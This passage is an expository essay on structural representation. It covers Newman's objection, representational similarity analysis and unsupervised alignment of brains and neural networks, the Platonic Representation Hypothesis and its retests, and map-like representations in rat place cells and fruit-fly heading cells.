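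But a structural realist who says this claims to know something besides structure, because they claim to know that the relation is natural. Frigg and Votsis object that scientists' views about which kinds are natural may change radically, so the claim faces the argument from discarded theories that Worrall wanted to escape. They also report Psillos's objection that telling natural relations from unnatural ones takes non-structural knowledge. Even so, appealing to natural relations seems to be the reply that gives up the least for someone willing to believe that the world has real divisions. Ketland points out that ontic structural realists can avoid Newman's objection in a similar way if they hold that reality consists of things under certain distinguished relations.

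Another option is to restrict the relations to causal ones. Votsis argues on Russell's behalf that a claim can be informative even if someone could have derived it without looking. If we count a pile of 133 objects and a pile of 123, we learn that there are 256 objects, although arithmetic already guarantees that 133 and 123 make 256. The comparison is not quite fair to Newman, because arithmetic doesn't reveal how many objects are in the piles, whereas set theory does guarantee that some relation has structure W. Votsis's reply works if the structural claim concerns the particular relations that cause the relations among our percepts. But then we need to understand what causing is and accept Russell's principle that percepts mirror their causes. If "causes" is only a label for whichever relation has the right structure, the theorem applies again.

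Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed in 2006 to restrict the relations to lawlike ones by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the Ramsey sentence. The existence of a set of pairs doesn't make it a law that they go together. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, raises two problems but regards neither as conclusive. First, claims about laws have not survived changes of theory as well as equations have. Physicists once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two massive bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Second, we seem to need the full meaning of the theory, which the Ramsey sentence was supposed to remove, to decide whether two properties go together by physical law or by some stricter necessity, as being water and being H₂O do.

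### Knowing some relations directly

Newman's solution was to allow direct knowledge of some relations, and Pierre Cruse has developed a modern version. People can observe the relation "part of", and it also holds among things they can't observe. In Ketland's examples, a thumb is part of a hand, blood cells are part of the thumb, and molecules are part of the cells. If we keep "part of" in the Ramsey sentence instead of replacing it with a variable, the sentence implies something definite about molecules.

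This gives up the doctrine that we know only the structure of the unobservable world, and it only partly answers Newman's objection. Frigg and Votsis report Peter Ainsworth's result that a version of the theorem still applies to any relations left as variables. We could know that molecules are parts of cells, but we would know nothing, not even the structure, of relations that are themselves unobservable, such as "has greater isospin than" in particle physics.

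### Isaac's two levels

Isaac thinks that Newman and Putnam misunderstood what people mean when they call two things isomorphic. He says such a claim works at two levels. At the conceptual level, it means that the two things have distinguished parts and relations that mirror each other, and that there is some reason to expect this, such as a mechanism that maps one onto the other. At the formal level, a mathematician can build models of both things and prove that the models are isomorphic. Newman's theorem guarantees a suitable model at the formal level, but it doesn't follow that the thing itself has the corresponding relations. For example, one could invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the order of the whole numbers, but the fractions don't have that order under "is less than".

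Isaac's best evidence comes from neuroscience. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that nerve fibres connect the retina to this area, so they had reason to expect a mapping, but they did not know which features of a scene the cells responded to. Spots of light and dark had no effect. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the cat's field of view, and a cell fired. They had assumed a correspondence before they knew which relations it involved, and then found some of those relations by experiment.

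This is a good account of how scientists use the idea, but it does not save Russell's view from Newman's objection. Isaac accepts that an isomorphism claim is meaningful only if the target already has some structure of its own, and he thinks this undermines strong forms of structural realism. The account also does not explain what makes some relations in the target distinguished. Hubel and Wiesel could use causation to pick out those relations, by changing what was on the screen and watching the cell.

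### What the objection implies for minds

Suppose a neuroscientist reports that a brain contains a structure isomorphic to the road with four towns. If any relation among neurons counts, then any four neurons have that structure, and so do the spoons. Putnam made a similar argument about computation in 1988. A cup of tea passes through a series of physical states as it cools, and we can label these states so that the series matches the steps of any simple computer program. Isaac replies that Putnam constructed the match instead of discovering it. The reply is fair, but in making it Isaac concedes that a match alone does not make the tea a computer.

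The neuroscientist can avoid triviality by naming the relations in advance, for example distance between patterns of activity in the brain and distance along the road. The claim might then be false, so evidence can count for it. This is enough for comparing a brain with a road, but it doesn't explain how the brain represents the road, because the neuroscientist chose the relations, and the animal has to find its way whether or not anyone is studying it. Something about the animal and its surroundings, besides structure, must pick out the relevant relations. It could be the causal links between the brain and the towns, or the way the animal's behaviour depends on some relations among its brain states and not others.

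## Comparing minds and networks by their patterns of similarity

Newman's objection no longer applies when researchers specify a relation before they look for a match, most often similarity. They ask people how alike pairs of things are, or measure how alike pairs of activity patterns are, and then check whether one set of similarities matches another.

### States seen and states imagined

In *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked whether imagined shapes are related to one another as visible shapes are. They had people rank all 105 pairs of 15 US states by similarity of shape, once from the names alone, which meant imagining the outlines, and once with the outlines in front of them. The two rankings were much alike, and in both, visible features of the outlines, such as straight or ragged borders, largely determined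 which states people grouped together.

Shepard and Chipman concluded that psychologists should look for what they called second-order isomorphism, a resemblance between the relations among things and the relations among inner states. For example, the inner state for a square should be more closely related to the inner state for a rectangle than to the one for a green flash.

Rankings are only behaviour, however, and someone who had just memorised that Colorado is a rectangle and that Florida has a panhandle could produce similar ones. In 1971 Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler ran an experiment that is harder to explain by memorised facts. As Isaac describes it, people judged whether two pictures showed the same solid object from different angles, and the time they took to answer increased in direct proportion to the angle between the two views. The time it takes to get from one mental state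 to another therefore corresponds to how far the object has turned. Shepard could establish this without knowing what the mental states are made of.

In 1998 Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on the same idea. He argued that representing objects means representing the similarities among them, so a visual system doesn't need to rebuild each object's shape inside the head. In his model, a few units each respond most strongly to one familiar shape and more weakly to shapes less like it. An unfamiliar animal might produce a strong response in the cow unit, a moderate one in the dog unit and almost none in the car unit, and these three strengths locate it in a space of shapes.

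Hahn and Chater (1998), in *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined*, objected that the similarities between objects in the world, which similarities between inner representations are supposed to match, are not well defined. For example, a long thin rectangle resembles a square in its number of corners but a needle in its proportions. Measuring the similarities between objects requires first choosing how to describe them, so the comparison is between two descriptions rather than between a description and the world. Such comparisons can still be useful, but every result depends on the chosen measure.

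### Whether differently built networks can share meanings

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the idea to meaning. He held that a concept is a position in the state space of a brain or network, and that two concepts are similar in meaning when their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that Churchland could not extend this account to comparisons between people. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would have to know that we have the same state space, and no two brains have the same neurons and connections. Identifying the spaces by the meaning of their dimensions would be circular, because sameness of meaning is what Churchland was trying to explain. They also argued that if a concept gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, then what I mean by "dog" depends on what I mean by "lightbulb". This, they said, would make communication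 and language learning impossible.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that relations among points fix their meanings, but argued that we can compare those relations across different spaces. They measure the distance between every two points in one network, do the same in the other, and correlate the two lists. With m stimuli, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances, however many units the network has. Rotating a space or changing its scale doesn't affect the correlation.

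Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four different encodings, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three encodings gave measurements of each sample's light at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over five units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three units in the middle layer, starting from different random weights. The distances in that layer correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across the three encodings based on measurements. Correlations with the fourth group were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, networks with different numbers of middle units also came to resemble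 one another.

Three of the encodings were already alike before any training. The distances between samples in the decimal encoding had a correlation of nearly 1 with the distances in the bump encoding, and the distances in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The list numbers are a better test, because their distances were almost unrelated to the others. But the list was sorted by colour. All the networks also had to give the same five answers, which tends to pull samples of one colour together whatever the encoding.

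Churchland thought the method decisively answered Fodor and Lepore, as long as we ask for similar meanings rather than identical ones. They replied in 1999 that he had missed the point, because they had never doubted that someone could find a way to measure distances. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives their example. One person places dogs at "small" on a dimension of size and "medium" on one of speed, while another places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness. The positions match, but the two people think of dogs quite differently.

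Laakso and Cottrell have more than geometry to rely on, because they label each point with the colour sample that produced it. We know that both networks are responding to the same samples because we know what caused each pattern. The matching distances show only that the two networks arrange the samples alike.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists now use a more general form of this method, called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Three pictures are enough to illustrate them.

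1. Show the same items to both systems and record the pattern that each item produces. Suppose the first system is the pair of neurons from the earlier example, which respond to a cat, a dog and a kettle. The second is an artificial network with three units, which gives (1, 1, 1) for the cat, (4, 1, 1) for the dog and (1, 5, 1) for the kettle.
2. Within each system, measure the distance between every two patterns.

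| Pair | Neurons | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 3 |
| Cat and kettle | 50 | 4 |
| Dog and kettle | 50 | 5 |

3. Correlate the two columns. The averages are 35 and 4, so the neurons' distances differ from their average by −30, 15 and 15, and the network's by −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying these row by row and adding the results gives 30 + 0 + 15 = 45. Dividing by the square root of 1,350 × 2, the two sums of squares, gives about 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

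Researchers can compare patterns of similarity without deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit, so they can compare very different kinds of recording. As Ramidi and Scharp recount in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues compared magnetic recordings and scans of human brains and recordings from single cells in macaque monkeys, all for the same 92 pictures of objects. About 101 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the similarities in the magnetic recordings matched those in the first visual area of the cortex. By about 132 milliseconds they matched those in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects.

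Some reported matches are weak. Taiqi He and colleagues compared similarities among words in a language model with similarities among listeners' brain responses to the same words, and found an average correlation of about 0.09. The square of that correlation is about 0.008, so one set of similarities accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other.

Even a high score can mislead, because two systems can arrange items alike while responding to different features of them. Dujmović and colleagues showed this by training networks on pictures in which a single pixel indicated the category. The networks learned to rely on that pixel and failed when it was missing. When the positions of the pixels mirrored the distances among the categories in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, these networks matched the monkey data as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. Without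 the pixel, the match was poor. The monkeys' brains were not responding to the pixel, so the experiment reproduces the problem in Fodor and Lepore's dog example.

The score also depends on which items the researcher picks. In a simpler simulation, the same team gave two systems different rules for computing similarity, one based on the distance between two objects' features and the other on the angle between them. The two systems happened to agree closely about birds and bicycles, but not about dogs and aeroplanes.

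### Alignment without labels

Representational similarity analysis works only if the researcher knows which pattern goes with which item. If someone switched the network's cat and kettle labels, its column would be 5, 4, 3 and the correlation would be −0.87. Unsupervised alignment discards the labels and searches for the pairing that makes the distances match best, much as Carnap's reader identifies the stations on an unlabelled railway map.

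Three items allow six pairings, so we can try them all. The correct pairing scores highest, with a correlation of 0.868, but swapping the cat and the dog gives 0.864. The kettle is easy to identify because it is far from both animals, while the cat and the dog are nearly interchangeable.

Twenty items allow more than two quintillion pairings, so researchers need a method that searches for a good one. A common choice uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which borrows its mathematics from the problem of moving goods between places at the lowest cost. Let Dᵢₖ be the distance between items i and k in the first system, and D′ⱼₗ the distance between items j and l in the second. Let Γᵢⱼ be the weight with which the method pairs i with j. Weights can't be negative, and if each system has n items, the weights for each item must add up to 1/n. The method looks for the weights that minimise

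Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

summed over all i, j, k and l. In words, whenever the method pairs i with j and k with l, it pays a penalty if i and k are not as far apart as j and l. The heavier the two pairings, the more the penalty counts.

Suppose we rub the letters off the scale map of the four towns at 0, 10, 30 and 60 km, and treat each centimetre as a kilometre. The correct pairing gives a weighted sum of squared errors of 0. Reversing the map pairs A with d, B with c, C with b and D with a, which makes four of the six distances wrong by 20. Each of the four counts twice, once in each order, and has a weight of ¼ × ¼, so the sum is 8 × 400 ÷ 16 = 200. The method therefore selects the correct pairing over the reversed one. If the towns were evenly spaced, the reversed pairing would also give 0, and the method could not distinguish the two.

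The search can also get stuck on a poor pairing that no small change improves, so researchers usually run it from many random starting points and keep the pairing with the least mismatch between the two patterns of similarity.

### Colour similarities in people and language models

In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied this method to a version of Poincaré's question about the cherry and the leaf. They asked people to rate how similar pairs of colours looked, using pairs from a set of 93 colours, and pooled the ratings by group. When they aligned groups of people with typical colour vision, the method paired the colours correctly without any information about which colour was which. It could not correctly align people with typical colour vision and colour-blind people. This failure shows that the method does not succeed with just any two sets of colour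 ratings.

The method would have failed for everyone if colours formed a perfectly symmetrical circle. Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle can be rotated to 12 positions without changing any distance between them, and their mirror image can be rotated to 12 more. All 24 pairings would match the distances perfectly, but only one would pair every hue with itself. The successful alignments are therefore evidence that the colour similarities of people with typical vision have no such symmetry, at least across these 93 colours and on average.

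An exchange of red and green like the one Poincaré imagined would therefore probably show up in the neighbour's ratings. But the neighbour's colour sensations might still be completely unlike ours and related to one another in the same way. No comparison of ratings could detect that, so the experiment does not refute Poincaré's claim that the quality of a sensation stays private.

In a 2024 article in *Scientific Reports*, Kawakita and colleagues compared the human ratings with ratings by two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings aligned closely with those of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's aligned less well. Like the rankings of the states, these ratings are answers to questions, so they don't show how the models arrange colours internally, which researchers have studied separately. Text also contains a lot of information about colour. People write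 about which colours look alike, and the colour codes used on web pages list amounts of red, green and blue, from which anyone can calculate a rough similarity.

### Matching pictures with words

The same approach works on the internal patterns of networks. A network encodes a word, a sentence or a picture as a list of numbers called an embedding, which is a point in a state space. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Brett Roads and Bradley Love found that a concept's similarities to other concepts form a kind of signature, which is much the same in embeddings based on text and in embeddings based on images. The more concepts there are, the easier it is to match the two sets of embeddings.

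Kaarina Aho, Roads and Love used this to model how children might learn words. Their program knew the correct pictures for some words. It then saw two new words and two new pictures, and chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to the known words best matched the new pictures' similarities to the known pictures. Guessing would be right half the time. The program was right about 80 per cent of the time when it knew 21 concepts, and about 90 per cent when it knew 83.

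Dominik Schnaus and colleagues gave their program no known pairs. Using one network trained on images and another trained on text, they searched for the one-to-one pairing of pictures and words that best preserved the similarities within each set. With 10 categories there are about 3.6 million possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best pairing was completely correct in some cases. They then built a program that names the contents of photographs without having seen a labelled photograph. On a standard test with 10 categories, it was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

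When K. Luo and colleagues compared several image networks with word embeddings, the networks trained without labels matched the embeddings better than those trained on photographs that people had labelled with words. Image networks are often trained with such labels, and the image network might have picked up some of the structure of language from them, but they can't be the whole explanation for the match. People still took the photographs, however, and chose what to photograph.

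Rishi Jha and colleagues worked with text alone. Their program, vec2vec, translates embeddings from one text network into those of another, without examples of the same text in both or access to the first network. It learns to convert both kinds of embedding into a common form and back. The researchers compared the translations with the second network's actual embeddings, using a measure that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The best results were about 0.92. The translations kept enough information to reveal facts about the original text and to reconstruct parts of it, so someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to learn what the documents were about. This is impressive evidence that text networks share a structure, but it is weaker evidence about where the structure comes from, because the networks all learned from human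 writing.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed as an explanation that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and texts to these shadows, and think that networks are recovering the world that casts them.

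Their mathematical argument concerns how often things occur together:

1. The world is a series of separate events, which occur with certain probabilities.
2. Each kind of data, such as pictures or text, records events by a fixed rule that never gives two different events the same record.
3. So the records of two events occur together equally often in every kind of data, because they occur together exactly when the events do.
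4. A network that learns to tell which records occur together will, with unlimited data and enough units, arrange its embeddings to reflect how often each pair does so.
5. So networks trained on different kinds of data end up with the same arrangement, except that one may be rotated relative to another.

The quantity that the embeddings reflect is called pointwise mutual information. For events a and b it is

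PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in one scene in 10, and appear together in one scene in 20. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only one scene in 100, so they appear together five times as often as chance would predict. Their PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. Under the argument's assumptions, this number is the same for photographs of rain and umbrellas as for the words. The network learns embeddings whose inner products (found by multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding the results) approximate these PMI values.

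The second premise is false of any real data. A photograph doesn't record a smell, and the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of different scenes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly applies only when no information is lost. Ramidi and Scharp add that plenty of writing doesn't record observations at all. The argument therefore explains why different networks might end up partly alike, but we can't use it to predict how alike they will become.

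Huh and colleagues also gave three reasons to expect more convergence as networks grow. Fewer arrangements work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find a good arrangement, and training favours simple ones. For evidence, they took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia, found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, but the highest overlap was only about 16%, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

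### Larger samples and better measures

Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested these findings in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and found that the size of a network can inflate its scores. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 10 layers each offer 100 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers offer 1,600. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items, so that any remaining match was accidental, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

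After this correction, the apparent trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Larger networks were still more alike in which items were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on neighbourhoods but not on distances. A shared geometry would guarantee shared neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still show the trend compare the identities of neighbours, while those that no longer show it compare distances, so the two groups differ in more than scale. The result might therefore reflect the difference between identities and distances as much as the difference between local and overall structure.

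Agreement about neighbours also depends on sample size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement between image networks and language models falls sharply in larger samples if researchers keep counting the same number of neighbours, but stays stable if they increase that number with the sample. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,000 pictures, but the closest 0.01 per cent of 100,000. Two networks can both group a picture with other pictures of dogs on beaches, yet differ in which ten of those they place nearest to it. So the convergence is real, but on present evidence it is agreement about fairly broad groups.

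How similar a mind and a network appear depends on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on a standard. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity between systems.

### Whose structure the networks share

Ramidi and Scharp argue that Huh and colleagues run together five claims about embeddings:

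1. Embeddings from different languages and kinds of data share a structure.
2. The amount of shared structure is increasing.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
4. Its accuracy is increasing.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

All the other claims depend on the first. The fourth and fifth also depend on the third. The second doesn't support any of these three, since networks could become more alike without becoming more accurate. Ramidi and Scharp accept the first claim, reject the fifth and take no position on the rest. Gröger and colleagues' findings support the first two claims for neighbourhoods but undermine the second for overall geometry.

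Against the fifth claim, Ramidi and Scharp point out that the shared structure includes things that don't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions, near the words for serpents and monsters, and so do pictures of dragons. The shared structure also includes qualities that depend on the observer. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second, so "hot" and "cold" probably don't name anything fundamental.

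Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure comes from human experience. Hikers come across mountains and trails together, so they write about them together and photograph them together. Recording equipment also reflects human senses, since an ordinary camera records roughly the wavelengths people can see and audio equipment covers the frequencies they can hear. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that similar training methods could impose a similar geometry on different data. They propose training networks on different kinds of data from a simulated world whose structure is known, and comparing human data with recordings from other species.

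Their objections work well against the fifth claim, but Huh and colleagues can abandon most of that claim. The mathematical argument concerns the probabilities of events, which could be as ordinary as rain. The third claim is also compatible with an origin in human experience, because people mostly see mountains and trails together where there are mountains with trails. Ramidi and Scharp themselves accept this when they describe the match between embeddings and the world as indirect and partial.

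Still, the third claim doesn't follow from the first. Two printings of a map with the same misplaced town agree perfectly with each other, but both are wrong about the road. Agreement also doesn't determine what the structures are about. If an image network matches a language model, the language model matches it equally well, but neither is about the other. The map also matches the four tones at 200, 300, 500 and 800 hertz, and someone who knew only that they matched could not tell whether either had anything to do with a road.

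Both networks' patterns for dogs may well be about dogs, but that would have to be because of how the patterns arose or what the networks do with them. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) reserve the word "representation" for brain activity that serves to convey information as part of the brain's overall function. Researchers can't establish this from a similarity score, because they can calculate the score without knowing whether the rest of the brain uses the activity.

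## When a correspondence counts as a representation

Most philosophers who think structural correspondence helps make something a representation also require the system to exploit the correspondence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds broad agreement that the system must do so in a way that explains its success at some task. Philosophers disagree about what exploiting a correspondence involves and whether a thermostat does it.

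### From small-scale models to maps in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could use it to try out actions before risking them. By a model Craik meant a physical process with the same pattern of relations as the process it imitates. One example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that calculates the height of the tide at a port, although it looks nothing like the sea.

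The philosopher Robert Cummins applied a similar idea to computers in 1989. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin illustrates it with a shop's stock program. One state of the program corresponds to the goods in stock and another to the goods sold. Subtraction then leads to a state that corresponds to the goods left.

In 1996 Cummins described a toy car that gets round a track without sensing the walls. The car carries a card with a slot cut along it. The turning wheels pull the card past a pin in the slot, and the pin steers the car left or right as the slot bends. If the slot has the same bends as the track, at corresponding distances, the car stays on course. A car that constantly read its position from sensors and looked up the steering angle for that position could follow the same path, but its steering would no longer depend on the distances along the card.

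The psychologist Randy Gallistel argued in 1990 that brains contain "functioning isomorphisms", in which an animal solves a problem about the world by operating on inner states that correspond to the world. For example, an ant can walk straight home after a winding search if its brain adds up the length and direction of each stretch of the trip. In 2004 O'Brien and Jon Opie argued that second-order resemblance could explain what the inner states of brains and artificial networks represent.

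In 2007, William Ramsey set a further test, which philosophers call the job description challenge. Anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it functions as one inside the system. Ramsey thought that models pass this test and detectors fail it. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the firing pin of a gun as an example of something that fails. The pin normally touches the bullet only when someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include it for that reason, but it is just a link in a chain of causes.

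In the later paper, Facchin separates the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing rather than another. Ramsey was asking the first question, while O'Brien and Opie were mainly concerned with the second.

### Four conditions taken from ordinary maps

Paweł Gładziejewski answered Ramsey in 2015 by working out what makes an ordinary map function as a map, and then requiring the same of inner states. As Facchin sets out the proposal, an inner structure represents a target if it meets four conditions:

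1. It corresponds structurally to the target.
2. The system exploits this correspondence to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The system can use the structure when the target is absent.
4. The system can detect errors in it.

The scale map of the four towns meets all four conditions when a walker uses it. Its distances match those on the road, and the walker relies on them to decide how much water to carry from C to D. The walker can plan the trip while in another country. If the cartographer has misplaced C at 35 km, the walker will reach it 5 km early and can conclude that the map is wrong.

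The second condition also explains why the map represents the road, even though the road matches the map equally well and the map matches itself even better. The walker uses the map to act on the road, not the other way round.

Gładziejewski distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the third condition. In the weaker version, the target isn't currently acting on both the inner structure and the part of the system that uses it. In the stronger version, the whole system has no causal contact with the target. The fourth condition is the most disputed. It seems possible to have a map without ever being able to discover its mistakes, and some defenders of structural representation drop the requirement.

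### What it takes to exploit a correspondence

Nicholas Shea has given the most detailed account of the second condition. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he defines a structural representation as one in which a relation among inner states itself represents a relation among the things those states represent. This is stricter than Gallistel's definition. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* points out that Gallistel requires only that the inner relation mirror the outer one, not that it have content of its own.

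On Shea's account, a correspondence is exploitable only if the system's processing responds systematically to the inner relation. Suppose four neurons in an animal's brain differ slightly in colour, and arranging them from palest to darkest happens to put them in the order of four towns on a road. The match is real, but no neuron responds to the colour of another. If a harmless dye reversed their colour order, the animal would behave as before.

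Artiga suggests that a much more impressive match might also go unused. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the scene, so the area looks like a map. One explanation is that neighbouring cells need strong connections with one another, and shorter connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells while keeping all their connections would not change what the animal sees.

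The outer relation also has to matter for what the system does. By Newman's theorem, the links among an animal's neurons correspond to some relation among any large enough collection of things, but almost none of those relations affects whether the animal finds food. Shea looks for outcomes that a system achieves in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced. The correspondence must then help to explain these successes directly, not just by accompanying another correspondence that explains them.

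These restrictions suggest an experiment, which Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski proposed in 2017 and Shea also uses. If a closer correspondence makes the system more likely to succeed and a looser one less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. The experiment is informative only if it changes the relations among the inner states without changing what each state responds to.

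### Place cells in the rat hippocampus

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. One cell might fire in the north-east corner of a box and another halfway along the south wall. Artiga notes that neighbouring cells are no more likely than distant ones to stand for neighbouring places, so the cells are not laid out like dots on a paper map. On this evidence alone, they might be a collection of separate detectors.

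Co-activation, the tendency of one cell's firing to set off another's, is the relation that corresponds to space. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, probably because they repeatedly fire in quick succession as the rat explores. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells often fire in sequences that trace routes it has taken. Before it sets off, they sometimes fire in the order of the route it is about to take.

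Shea proposes that rats use these sequences to choose short routes. Suppose a rat at S wants to reach food at F. One route passes through P and Q, and a longer one through U, V, W and X. If each cell takes 10 milliseconds to activate the next, the sequence S–P–Q–F takes 30 milliseconds and the sequence S–U–V–W–X–F takes 50. A rat that follows whichever sequence finishes first will take the shorter route. It succeeds because the links among its cells correspond to the distances among the places.

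The rat's success also narrows down what the links represent. They correspond equally well to an identical maze in another building, but the layout of that maze doesn't explain how this rat gets its food. The rat's success may not settle whether the links represent distance or travel time, because on a level floor, places that are close together are also quick to travel between. An experimenter could separate the two by covering one route with deep sand.

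The same account allows for misrepresentation. Suppose the cells for U and F become linked although a wall separates those places. The sequence S–U–F takes only 20 milliseconds, so the rat chooses it and runs into the wall. The link falsely represents U as being next to F. For Shea, talk of representation is valuable because it explains success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

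It is less certain that real rats plan this way. Shea discusses three ways a rat might use its place cells, which the philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguished. The rat might store a list of pairs of connected places, like a set of short sentences. It might run through separate sequences and compare how long they take, as in the example. Or activity might spread from one cell across the whole network at once, so that the network works like a complete map. Shea accepts that much of the evidence about sequences in resting rats fits the list. If rats do use a list, co-activation would not represent nearness.

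John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, doubts that the sequences drive navigation at all. Shea concedes that the evidence is inconclusive. Rats might rely instead on a successor representation, which records how often the animal goes on from each place to each of the others.

Experiments that interfere with the cells provide better evidence, though not for every condition. In 2015 Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in the brains of sleeping mice whenever a chosen place cell fired. When the mice woke up, they headed for that cell's place. The cell's activity while the mice were somewhere else had guided their later behaviour, so the experiment supports the second and third conditions for a single cell and its place.

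Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) used light to activate place cells in mice as they ran through a virtual corridor and licked a spout for a reward at one location. When the researchers activated cells for the rewarded location, the mice tended to lick as if they had reached it. This is strong evidence that place cells guide action, and misrepresentation would explain this kind of mistake.

Chongxi Lai and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether an animal can use a representation when its target is absent. A computer estimated a location from a rat's hippocampal activity and moved the rat there in a virtual arena. The rats learned to reach goals by producing the right activity, without walking. They could also move a virtual object to a distant goal in the same way while staying where they were. So a rat can activate the pattern for a place on purpose when it is somewhere else.

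None of these experiments shows that rats exploit the links between cells, because each depends on which places the cells stand for. A better test of Shea's proposal would change the links without changing any cell's preferred place. If the rat then chose different routes, the links would be guiding it. The fourth condition needs separate evidence. Rats learn new routes when a familiar one is blocked, but this does not show whether they detect an error in a map or just stop doing something that no longer brings food.

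### The fruit fly's ring of heading cells

A fruit fly has a ring-shaped structure in the middle of its brain that works rather like a compass. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded its activity while tethered flies walked on a ball surrounded by a screen. They found a single patch of activity that moved round the ring as the fly turned. A visible landmark kept the patch aligned with the fly's heading. In the dark the patch still moved, driven by signals from the fly's own movements, but it drifted from the true heading.

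Positions around the ring correspond to directions around the fly, so the first condition is easy to establish. But a ring is symmetrical, like a circle of evenly spaced hues, so its structure can't determine which position stands for which direction. The pairing differs from fly to fly, and each fly's history of encounters with landmarks determines it.

When Sung Soo Kim and colleagues (2017) used light to activate cells elsewhere on the ring, a new patch of activity appeared there and the old one died away. This suggests that the connections among the cells allow only one heading at a time, with neighbouring cells supporting each other and distant ones suppressing each other. The connections matter here rather than the circular shape. Rats and mice also have cells that track head direction, but these aren't laid out in a ring.

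To find out whether the fly uses the patch, Jonathan Green and colleagues (2019) studied flies that were keeping to a straight course. They activated selected neurons with a chemical, which briefly rotated the patch although the flies had not turned. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the patch back to its earlier position, as if they had veered off course. So the patch guides action, as the second condition requires.

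The experiment also suggests that the fly uses a relation between inner states. Different flies hold different courses, so when the patch is in the same position, one fly may need to turn left and another right. A fixed response to each position would not produce this. Green and colleagues proposed that the brain compares the current heading with a stored goal and uses the difference to set the direction and size of the turn. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires and colleagues identified cells that signal the goal and others that combine it with the heading to steer the fly. This is more direct evidence of an exploited relation than the place-cell experiments.

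Evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. The fly can track its heading without seeing a landmark, but not without input from its own movements, so this is at most a partial case of using the structure without the target. When a landmark reappears after darkness, the patch can return to its correct position. That removes an error, but it may happen only because the visual signal overrides the old activity, without the brain registering the error.

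### Whether detectors meet the definition too

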